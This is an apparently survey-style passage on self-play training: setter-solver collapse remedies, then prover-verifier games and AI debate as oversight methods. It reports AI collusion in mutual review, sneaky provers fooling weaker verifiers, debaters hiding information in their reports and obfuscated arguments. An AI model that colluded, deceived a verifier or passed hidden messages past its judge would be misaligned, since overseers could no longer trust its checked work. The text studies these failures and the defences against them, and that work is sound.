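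The payoff's slope is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, their new positions are

*x*′ = *x* − η*y* and *y*′ = *y* + η*x*.

Squaring and adding gives

*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²),

so every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 with η = 0.1, the players go once round in about 63 steps and end up 37% further away. With infinitely small steps, they would follow a perfect circle forever.

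The update rule makes a large difference, as the same starting point shows.

| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| *x* steps first, then *y* responds to the new *x* | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both step at once, using twice the current slope minus the previous one | 0.61 |

Taking turns keeps *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* exactly constant, so the players neither escape nor converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) describes this as preserving energy, as a frictionless pendulum does. The third rule, optimistic gradient descent, predicts the opponent's next move by extending the recent trend. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) extends this method to rules that use a longer history of slopes.

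When the players are neural networks, training changes their parameters, which affect their moves only indirectly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycles can persist in this setting, and that training can stop at points that aren't equilibria. A player gets stuck there because small changes to its parameters no longer change its move, even though a different move would bring a higher reward.

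### How far the comparison goes

Mode collapse also occurs in self-play. If the setter writes task *t* with probability φ(*t*) and receives reward *r*(*t*) for it, its average reward is the sum of φ(*t*)*r*(*t*) over all tasks. This is highest when the setter writes only the task with the highest reward. A reward that scores each task separately therefore gives the setter no reason to vary them, so any variety has to come from the solver's learning or from an extra term in the reward.

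A setter can also face something like vanishing gradients, because it learns only from differences between the rewards of its tasks. Alice, the setter, stopped learning in the maze once Bob could beat every task it tried, because all of those tasks earned zero reward.

Cycling carries over to setter-solver training if learning one subject makes the solver forget another. Suppose a small solver can be good at algebra or geometry but not both, and the setter gets more reward when the solver fails. Let *x* be the solver's leaning, from −1 for algebra to 1 for geometry, and *y* the setter's choice of subject on the same scale. A success rate of (1 + *xy*)/2 gives the same game, except that the solver raises *xy* and the setter lowers it. The setter can keep switching subjects while the solver relearns each one and forgets the other. A solver with enough capacity for both subjects avoids this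 because it still knows geometry when the setter returns to it.

Training a setter differs from training a GAN in other ways. A GAN has a fixed target, the real data, but a setter has none unless the designer supplies reference tasks. GAN designers want the generator to converge, but a setter that converges has stopped adapting to the solver. Most self-play games also aren't zero-sum. A language model can randomise, unlike the one-number generator, although training often removes much of that randomness.

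Loss of variety is much better documented than cycling between a setter and a solver, for which there is little direct evidence. Liu and colleagues reproduced Zhao and colleagues' observation that one role's reward falls as the other's rises. They suggest that if this happens without any change in learnable information, the players may be gaming their rewards. But rewards would also move in opposite directions if tasks became harder for a while.

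### Old problems in new words

Most of the evidence comes from R-Zero, in which Huang and colleagues used the solver's majority vote as the answer key. Its repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by how many words and phrases they share, then reduces each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while repetition increased. The penalty compares questions only within one batch, so it misses repeats from earlier rounds. It also misses problems that are worded differently but solved the same way. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits a farm has if its chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, and another might ask how many cars there are among 10 cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels in total. Both require the same two equations, and the answer to both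 is 4.

GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors, and the share it classified as equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, about the same as before training.

Li, He and colleagues changed both what the system compares and how far back it looks. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, replacing concrete things such as rabbits with generic variables. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure the similarity between two solutions. Let *m* be a new question's highest similarity to any stored question and *a* its average similarity to all of them. The setter's penalty is

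½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25).

The first part discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages returning to a well-covered area. A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward in this system. The setter's penalty for repetition within a batch still applies, and it now uses the same measure of similarity. The solver trains on 70% new questions and 30% stored ones.

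With these changes, the four-billion-parameter solver reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. The eight-billion-parameter solver reached 56.5, compared with R-Zero's best score of 54.7. Removing the whole memory component lowered the smaller solver's score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of solutions lowered it to 50.5. GPT-4o judged 53% of the new questions to be repeats of old ones, down from 59% without the changes.

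### Familiar problems and invalid ones

*OCNR* (2026) describes a similar decline, in which the setter drifts towards problems that the solver has already learned. Its remedy measures novelty from the solver's internal state instead of the question's wording or solution. A small detector is trained to recognise questions like those in the solver's past training data, and the setter receives a higher reward for questions that the detector classifies as unfamiliar.

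Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the design for comparison, so their paper, *Questioning the Questions*, describes it in more detail. The system represents each question as a point in a high-dimensional space by averaging the solver's final-layer activations over the question's text. The detector learns a single centre for familiar questions and measures novelty as distance from that centre. Novelty has a weight of 0.3 in the setter's reward. The setter writes 20,000 questions per round, twice the usual number, so that the detector can compare questions used in training with questions held back.

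A single centre is a crude summary of the questions the solver has trained on. If they cover algebra and geometry, the centre lies somewhere between the two, and a new kind of question that falls near it may look familiar.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested both remedies alongside R-Zero and their own system, R-Quest. The table gives each method's best average on the seven mathematics benchmarks within five rounds.

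| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero on the Qwen model shrank from 3.5 points in the original paper to 0.7 in this comparison, and OCNR's was 0.5. On the other model, OCNR did slightly worse than R-Zero. These results come from versions rebuilt by a team with a competing method. The scoring also differs, since the untrained Qwen model scored higher than in the *R-Diverse* tests. Taking the best round hides any later decline, which both methods aim to prevent. Even so, the benefit of novelty rewards looks smaller and less certain than the original results suggest.

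R-Quest combines a check for novelty with a check for validity. For novelty, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and the setter earns no difficulty reward if any of them is the same exercise with changed details. If a fraction *p* of the batch is of the same type as a question, that question passes with probability about (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 66% when *p* is 5% but only 17% when *p* is 20%, so the check mainly suppresses types that have become common. For validity, the solver can answer "invalid", and the setter loses reward when more than half of the solver's attempts give that answer.

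By the fifth round, the five most common types of exercise made up 69% of R-Zero's training questions, compared with 24% for R-Quest. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions even more varied, but the solver did worse throughout. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises, which would have been useful.

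The difference between R-Zero and R-Quest was much clearer after ten rounds, when R-Zero had fallen to 34.6, well below the untrained model, and R-Quest had reached 51.9. R-Quest collapsed late in training when run without its validity check, but without its novelty check it declined more gradually and stayed above the untrained model. Invalid questions seem to have done more damage than repeated ones, so a designer whose solver is getting worse should check the answer keys before adding a novelty reward.

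R-Quest had outside help in learning to recognise bad questions. Its solver first trained on about 1,900 questions that a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had labelled as valid or invalid. That training alone raised the Qwen model's score by less than a point, so most of the gain came later.

*The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) offers a proof that its repetition penalty makes curriculum collapse impossible. The proof rules out collapse onto repeated signatures, which are the system's labels for tasks. This is useful only if tasks with different signatures teach different things, and labels can fail badly at this. R-Zero groups tasks by their wording, which split the most common type of exercise in one sample into 22 groups.

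### A solver that leaves the setter without reward

The solver can also lose variety, which stopped the setter from learning in one of the runs by Bailey and colleagues described earlier. Their setter gets no reward when all eight attempts at a theorem have the same result. If each attempt has an even chance of success, this happens less than 1% of the time. If the solver has become so predictable that the chance is 1% or 99%, all eight results match about 92% of the time.

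That run used CISPO, an update rule that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Bailey and colleagues found that the solver's entropy dropped quickly. Entropy measures how spread out the solver's choices are, and it is zero when the solver always makes the same one. With self-play, the fitted ceiling on the share of theorems proved was essentially the same as with CISPO and no setter.

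With the update rule that Bailey and colleagues preferred and used in their main run, entropy stayed stable and the setter kept learning. The setter may in turn have helped to keep entropy stable. When the same rule trained the solver without a setter, the solver's entropy declined, though more slowly than with CISPO. They think the supply of new theorems helped to keep it up.

The two rules train on different problems, and the preferred one used a learning rate three times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. A cleaner test would keep CISPO and add an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Bailey and colleagues recommend these additions for anyone using such a method but didn't test them. It is much more certain that a predictable solver leaves the setter unrewarded, because this follows from the reward formula.

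### Taking words away from the setter

A novelty reward adds another score that the setter can learn to exploit. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts what the setter can write. For each batch, the method blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the setter's vocabulary, except for a few needed for formatting. A blocked token has a probability of zero, so training can't gradually overcome the restriction.

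With 25% of tokens blocked, a phrase that needs ten particular tokens is available in only about 6% of batches, so the setter can't rely on one fixed template. The method doesn't guarantee new ideas, because the setter could still ask the same question in other words. But the questions did become more varied in meaning as well as wording, including among those that another model judged well posed.

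The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds. The two entropy controls, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, limit the setter's update on the tokens that reduce its entropy most.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Self-play | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| With KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| With Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| With 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
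| With 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points from the stronger restriction. The smaller model gained one point from the weaker restriction and lost almost two from the stronger one. The one-point gain came entirely from one benchmark, the AMC competition problems. Without that benchmark, the smaller model's average would be about half a point lower than with ordinary self-play, while the larger model's gain would still be about three points.

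To test the questions separately from self-play, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the larger model's runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained new four-billion-parameter solvers on them. Solvers trained on questions written with blocked tokens scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for those trained on questions from ordinary self-play, which suggests that the questions themselves were better.

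Dineen and colleagues attribute the original loss of variety to the setter settling on templates that satisfy its reward, but their figures for the larger model don't fit this explanation well. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average agreement with its own majority answer rose from 0.71 to 0.92, although the setter gets no reward for questions above 0.7. By the last round, only 6.4% of the ordinary setter's questions fell in the range that earns a reward, compared with 17.6% when the system blocked tokens. This setter looks more like Alice, stuck on tasks that no longer earned a reward, than like a setter that had found an ideal template.

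Blocking tokens lowered the average score by 1.4 points when an eight-billion-parameter setter wrote questions for a four-billion-parameter solver. Raising the setter's sampling temperature, a simpler way to make its choices more random, failed. At a temperature of 1.5 or more, the setter couldn't produce enough valid questions to fill a batch.

### What controlling entropy can do

Blocking tokens also kept entropy up in a model that trained on ordinary school mathematics problems without a setter. In normal training, entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 over 100 steps. Blocking 5% of tokens left final entropy 3.8 times higher, but accuracy hardly changed. Entropy matters in self-play mainly because it keeps solve rates away from 0 and 1, so a designer shouldn't expect higher entropy to improve the solver directly.

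Entropy control also can't correct a bad answer key. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies solvers that earn reward for agreeing with themselves. It finds that encouraging exploration can preserve more correct answers among the solver's attempts, but doesn't correct a wrong majority or repair a solver that has already collapsed. Entropy control therefore has to start early, and it works best alongside a reliable check on the answers.

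### Past opponents, replay and the speed of each player

In the *xy* game, a player could escape the cycle by training against its opponent's past positions as well as the current one. Over a full circle, those positions average to zero, which is the equilibrium, so a player that responds to the average has no incentive to keep moving. Game-playing systems have long trained against past opponents, and Plappert and colleagues did so in a fifth of the games between Alice and Bob.

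*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game. The experiment restricted one player's choices and let both players keep learning. The restricted player's average result fell from about −0.05 to −0.93 in ordinary self-play, but only to −0.42 when the players trained with a population of five policies. Against a fixed opponent, it fell to −0.23. Most of the loss in ordinary self-play therefore came from the two players adapting to each other, and training with a population only partly reduced it. The population result comes from three runs of a very small game.

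The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes language-model systems in which separate groups of models evaluate one another instead of relying on their own judgements. Replay is an option for the solver that needs less compute, since training on stored tasks is much like training against past setters. *R-Diverse* provides the best evidence for replay, as its score fell from 52.6 to 51.2 when its 30% share of stored questions was removed. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* uses a 20% share and removes duplicates from the stored tasks first.

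Apart from any effect on forgetting, replay may help because old questions may have more accurate answer keys than new ones. *R-Diverse* stores each question with the answer key from its own round, and R-Zero's keys became less accurate with every round. If the early keys contain mistakes, replay will preserve them. Replay also doesn't directly lead the setter to write different tasks, so the setter needs a novelty reward or some other incentive.

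The evidence is weakest for changing the players' relative speeds. In the *xy* game with simultaneous steps, giving the players different step sizes η₁ and η₂ doesn't stop the spiral, which still widens by a factor of √(1 + η₁η₂) per step. It helps only if one player responds almost completely before the other moves. If *y* must stay between −1 and 1 and always moves to its best response, the payoff becomes |*x*|, and *x* can descend steadily to within one step of zero.

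In self-play, that would mean training the solver fully on each set of tasks before updating the setter, which takes a lot of compute. R-Diverse and R-Quest compromise with five setter updates and fifteen solver updates per round, but neither tested other ratios. A solver that learns too fast can leave the setter without reward, as Bob did to Alice, while a setter that hardly changes will soon run out of useful tasks, as the frozen setter did. The share of new tasks with solve rates strictly between 0 and 1 is a reasonable guide to the ratio. If it falls because the solver now gets everything right, the setter needs more updates or more varied output. If it falls because the solver fails every time, the solver needs more training before the setter's next update, provided the tasks are solvable.

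## When a judge must decide: prover-verifier games and debate

No program can confirm that a legal argument holds or that a long informal proof has no gap, so a person or another model has to judge the work. The judge is often weaker than the model that produced it. Majority voting doesn't solve this, because it only compares a model's attempts with one another. In prover-verifier games and debate, the stronger model argues for its answer, and the judge must decide whether to accept each argument. The arguing model is therefore setting tasks for the judge, and it can go wrong in the same ways as any other setter. It may learn to pose checking tasks that are uninformative, misleading or too hard for anyone.

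### A prover that always argues for yes

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a game for yes-or-no questions between a powerful, untrusted model, the prover, and a weaker model that the designer trusts, the verifier. The prover sends one message about the question, and the verifier then gives a probability *v* that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log *v* whatever the correct answer is, so the two cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no.

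The game should produce a verifier that is complete, meaning some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

A one-bit example shows how the game can fail to reach this outcome. The bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether it is 1. The prover sees the bit, but the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send either a blank or the bit's true value, so the message "1" proves that the bit is 1. The table compares the losses, in bits, from two ways of playing when the verifier's probabilities must stay between 1% and 99%.

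| Prover | Verifier | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the true bit | Believes "1" and nothing else | 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Always sends a blank | Answers 50% to every message | 1 | 1 |

The second row describes a Nash equilibrium. The prover gains nothing by sending a proof while the verifier ignores every message, and the verifier gains nothing by learning to recognise a proof while the prover never sends one. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can start a useful protocol alone.

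Whether this outcome persists depends on the order of play. If the verifier moves first and commits to believing only "1", the prover's best response is to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier's loss falls to 0.01. The verifier has no reason to commit to ignoring messages, because its loss would then be 1.

If the prover commits first, it chooses blanks, which give the verifier no information, because a loss of 1 is better than 3.33. A well-calibrated verifier gives an average probability of one half in both rows, but the logarithm makes the prover's loss large in the cases where *v* is 1%. A prover whose reward was *v*, instead of a loss of −log *v*, would be indifferent between the two rows.

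The verifier must also commit to a policy before it sees the question. Otherwise its best policy for that question is to output the right answer, and it learns nothing about checking proofs. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play and found that every equilibrium is complete and sound only in the two where the verifier moves first and the question comes afterwards. When both players choose at the same time, before seeing the question, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover.

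Training can still find the good protocol without a strict order. In the one-bit game, suppose the prover sends "1" for half of the 1s and a blank in every other case. A blank then means 1 only a third of the time. Once the verifier learns this, "1" is much more convincing than a blank, so the prover sends it more often, which makes blanks even less convincing. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends at the good protocol if the prover starts with some chance of sending every permitted message and the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

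The researchers tested the idea on small images that each contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could examine only part of an image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover, or the messages themselves, to fool it. In the best of four runs, the verifier still accepted every true case and almost never accepted a false one.

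A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false case under the same attack. (The results table lists this as a precision of zero, but a verifier that accepts all the true cases can't have zero precision, so the figure must be the share of false cases it rejected.) Cooperative training had produced a code that worked only while the prover was honest, and the verifier's high accuracy during training didn't reveal this.

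### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model was prompted to act as either a helpful prover, rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, or a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect, convincing ones. In each round, they first trained a smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier provers, and then trained the provers against that verifier.

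A model trained only for correct answers became accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them. In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds went on. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The form of the reward mattered. One version gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role, and otherwise used the verifier's score as the reward. Under this version, the sneaky prover learned to be wrong long before it learned to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. The version that worked better gave the same penalty to any solution with a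 below-average score, whether or not it was correct, so both provers had to be convincing first.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much compute as the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

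The game reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee removed the tax by splitting the prover's job in two. They first train a solver to answer correctly and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

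On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. The 22.3% probably understates how well the ordinary game can do, since their prover had to write its proof without private reasoning first. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Both this system and the one it improves on need known answers during training, so neither yet covers questions that nobody can mark.

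### Letting the verifier ask questions

A verifier that receives a single message can't follow up on anything suspicious. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also found a theoretical limit to the single-message game. Its equilibria match sound protocols when the prover never randomises and the verifier chooses among fixed rules, but the match can fail under looser restrictions. In the game they propose instead, the verifier and prover exchange several messages, and each player's loss depends on the worst question instead of the average one. They prove that when the verifier commits first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems.

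In their first test, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, were the same apart from the labels. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and query the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly with this kind of exchange, but improved little under the single-message game, which doesn't allow queries.

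In the second test, which was closer to practical use, a GPT-4o prover and a GPT-4o-mini verifier discussed whether a Python program met its specification. The researchers had planted subtle bugs in half the programs. Accuracy in the multi-round games was about 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone.

Part of that gain arose because the lone verifier was a weak baseline. It started out rejecting most programs, and training used only the conversations in which the verifier had been right. The lone verifier was therefore trained mostly on correct rejections and became even more reluctant to accept programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. Average accuracy in the games changed little, but worst-case results improved in every game.

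More recent models are hard to fool, but they still accept some wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test on difficult science questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The researchers told the prover to defend a plausible wrong answer, and the verifier accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18.

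These provers followed instructions and weren't trained against the verifier, so a game that rewarded success could produce much higher rates. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that a language model near the limit of its knowledge may miss a flawed argument or reject a sound one. The designer therefore can't assume soundness and completeness and has to treat them as goals for training.

### Two agents that approve each other

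Checking can also fail when the same two models review each other's work repeatedly. *PROVE* studies a ten-episode game, designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which each agent completes a task and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. An agent may accept the work only after receiving its partner's complete work log. A log is usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule allows only rejection.

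After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. Each match earns both agents 10 points. If a partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it blindly earns 10*p* on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). Blind acceptance therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one half. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks. If both accept everything, each would average 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both follow the rule.

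No weights change during the game. The agents learn by writing notes to themselves, and the feedback in those notes is accurate. An agent that rejects unverified work keeps reading that its verdict was wrong, and it eventually relaxes the rule. The untrained model never accepted work without a log in the first episode, but by the sixth, every agent had done so at least once.

An obvious remedy is to penalise acceptance of bad work. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. Without evidence, the average rewards are

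accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*.

Accepting earns more when 2*p* > (1 − *p*)(2 + λ), which rearranges to

λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed this threshold to make rejection worthwhile.

| Share of partner's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works at the start of training can therefore stop working as the agents improve. A very large penalty also makes training noisy, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

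The training method in *PROVE* rewards evidence. A program compares the messages with the original log to check whether the whole log arrived, and the reward for a verdict depends on the result.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Full log didn't arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejection is now better for every value of *p*. With the log, a correct judgement earns more than refusing to check, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy either. The update also credits each kind of output separately: a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts it can affect, a note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, and work on a task gets credit for solving that task.

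This training produced the fall in collusion from 65% to 1% described earlier. The model still accepted in 92% of cases when the full log arrived, as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. Across all conditions, it rejected 70% of defective work, up from 25%. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for its partner. There was no collusion when the rule was reworded or the message length was halved.

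The trained agents still read feedback that their rejections were wrong, but it affected them less. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time and usually acted on it in the next episode. The trained model wrote such a note 32% of the time and acted on 9% of those notes.

When the log doesn't fit within the message limit, the trained agents reject nearly everything, including the 87% of work that is correct. They follow the rule, but their verdicts no longer distinguish good work from bad, and only a higher message limit fixes this. The evaluation also covered only ten task sequences in one environment, with a rule that a program could check by comparing text. If deciding what counts as evidence takes judgement, the designer again needs a trustworthy judge.

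### Opposed debaters and easy disputes

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who picks the winner. If the winner earns 1 and the loser −1, their rewards always add up to zero, so the models cannot both gain by colluding. In *Code-A1*, by contrast, easier tests raised the combined reward of the coder and the tester.

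One model can play both debaters as long as each side receives credit only for its own reward. Pooled rewards would sum to zero in every debate, so the model would learn nothing.

Zero-sum rewards remove the gain from collusion, but they don't guarantee a useful debate. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge design is safe. They could argue about a difficult stress calculation or about a misprinted date in the report. If each has an even chance of winning either dispute, both expect a reward of zero whichever they choose, so the reward gives them no reason to choose the calculation.

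A small extra term in the reward can make both debaters prefer the easy dispute. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 from each debater's reward for a long argument, and only the calculation requires one. Each debater expects a reward of −0.1 from arguing about the calculation and 0 from arguing about the date, so both gain by choosing the date, and the judge learns nothing about the bridge. The game is no longer zero-sum, so collusion in the ordinary sense is possible again. The designer can avoid this by setting a fixed length limit, or by penalizing each debater only for the amount by which its argument is longer than its opponent's, since the two penalties then cancel out.

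The debater with the better case usually has a reason to raise the hard point. If it would win a dispute about the calculation 90% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.8 from that dispute and zero from one about the date. Its opponent would rather dispute the date, so the rules have to let either side force a dispute on the point it thinks is decisive.

Debaters may also have aims that the reward doesn't cover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shade its reports within that tolerance to reveal information about an unrelated matter, and still win. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If both debaters wanted to pass on the same information, they would share an interest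 even though their rewards from the judge were strictly opposed.

Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds. Their results are mathematical, so they show that such shading is possible but not that trained models do it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can in principle settle a question even when the full argument is far too long for the judge to check. Suppose one debater has done a calculation with a million steps and claims that both halves are correct. The opponent chooses a half to dispute, the debater splits that half in two, and the opponent chooses again. After 20 rounds one step remains, which the judge can check. If the calculation contains an error and the opponent knows where it is, the opponent can lead the judge to it.

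The opponent may know that there is an error without knowing where. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and the standard example uses prime numbers. Let *x* be a 600-digit product of two different large primes. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that *x* isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and no known method can find out which in a reasonable time.

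If the opponent picks a range at random, it is right one time in ten. The debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. Finding the factor takes about 300 correct guesses in a row, so the opponent will almost certainly end up at a true claim, and the judge will wrongly declare the dishonest debater the winner. A judge who accepted the Miller–Rabin test as evidence could settle this particular case, but many arguments have no such shortcut.

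The dishonest debater wins by turning an easy question into one that neither side can answer, and it doesn't need to know where its own error lies. A setter that asks for SHA-256 digests uses a similar strategy.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, a debater has to write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge, which gives up much of the benefit of focusing on one small part.

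### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) still narrow the debate to smaller claims, but they no longer ask the opponent to find the error. The opponent becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
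2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. If the prover said "too high" or "too low", it earns reward when the new probabilities bear this out and loses reward when they don't. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

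If the earlier probability was *p*, the outcome is 1 for true or 0 for false, and *a* is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", the prover's reward for the round is proportional to

*a* × (outcome − *p*).

In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that *x* is certainly not prime and give each of the ten "no factor here" claims a probability of 90%. Nine of the ten are true. Suppose the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If it can't tell the ranges apart, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, for an average of

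0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can no longer gain from a flaw that neither side can find, but it would still gain 0.1 every time if it knew that a particular claim was true.

The estimator could also attack an honest argument by giving low probabilities to many true subclaims. To protect the honest prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. The claim is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance.

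They also assume that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, except on a small share of questions. Under both assumptions, an honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. The estimator also has a strategy that limits any prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit needs neither assumption, so a good estimator can keep false arguments from winning on average, even though a true but unstable argument may lose.

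In this equilibrium, the prover commits first, unlike in the prover-verifier game. The estimator builds its strategy by querying the prover many times, so the prover's policy must be fixed beforehand. In training, the estimator therefore needs time to adapt to each version of the prover.

The honest prover's guaranteed reward can be very small. The million-step calculation is split in half at each of 20 levels, and an error in either half overturns the whole, so ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. The reward in the last round can be as high as 1. The computation the estimator needs also grows with the inverse square of the error the designer allows, so protecting such a small reward would take an enormous amount of computation.

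The protocol suits claims that rest on several independent pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive. But the number of subclaims per round, *q*, must stay small, because the computation required contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. This factor applies to a strategy that works for any set of subclaims, and a simple case such as the equal ranges above needs much less computation.

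A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since studied stability further, again in theory. No published experiment appears to have trained models with this protocol, so nobody knows whether practical training would find the estimator's strategy or useful arguments are stable enough.

### Tests of debate with people and models

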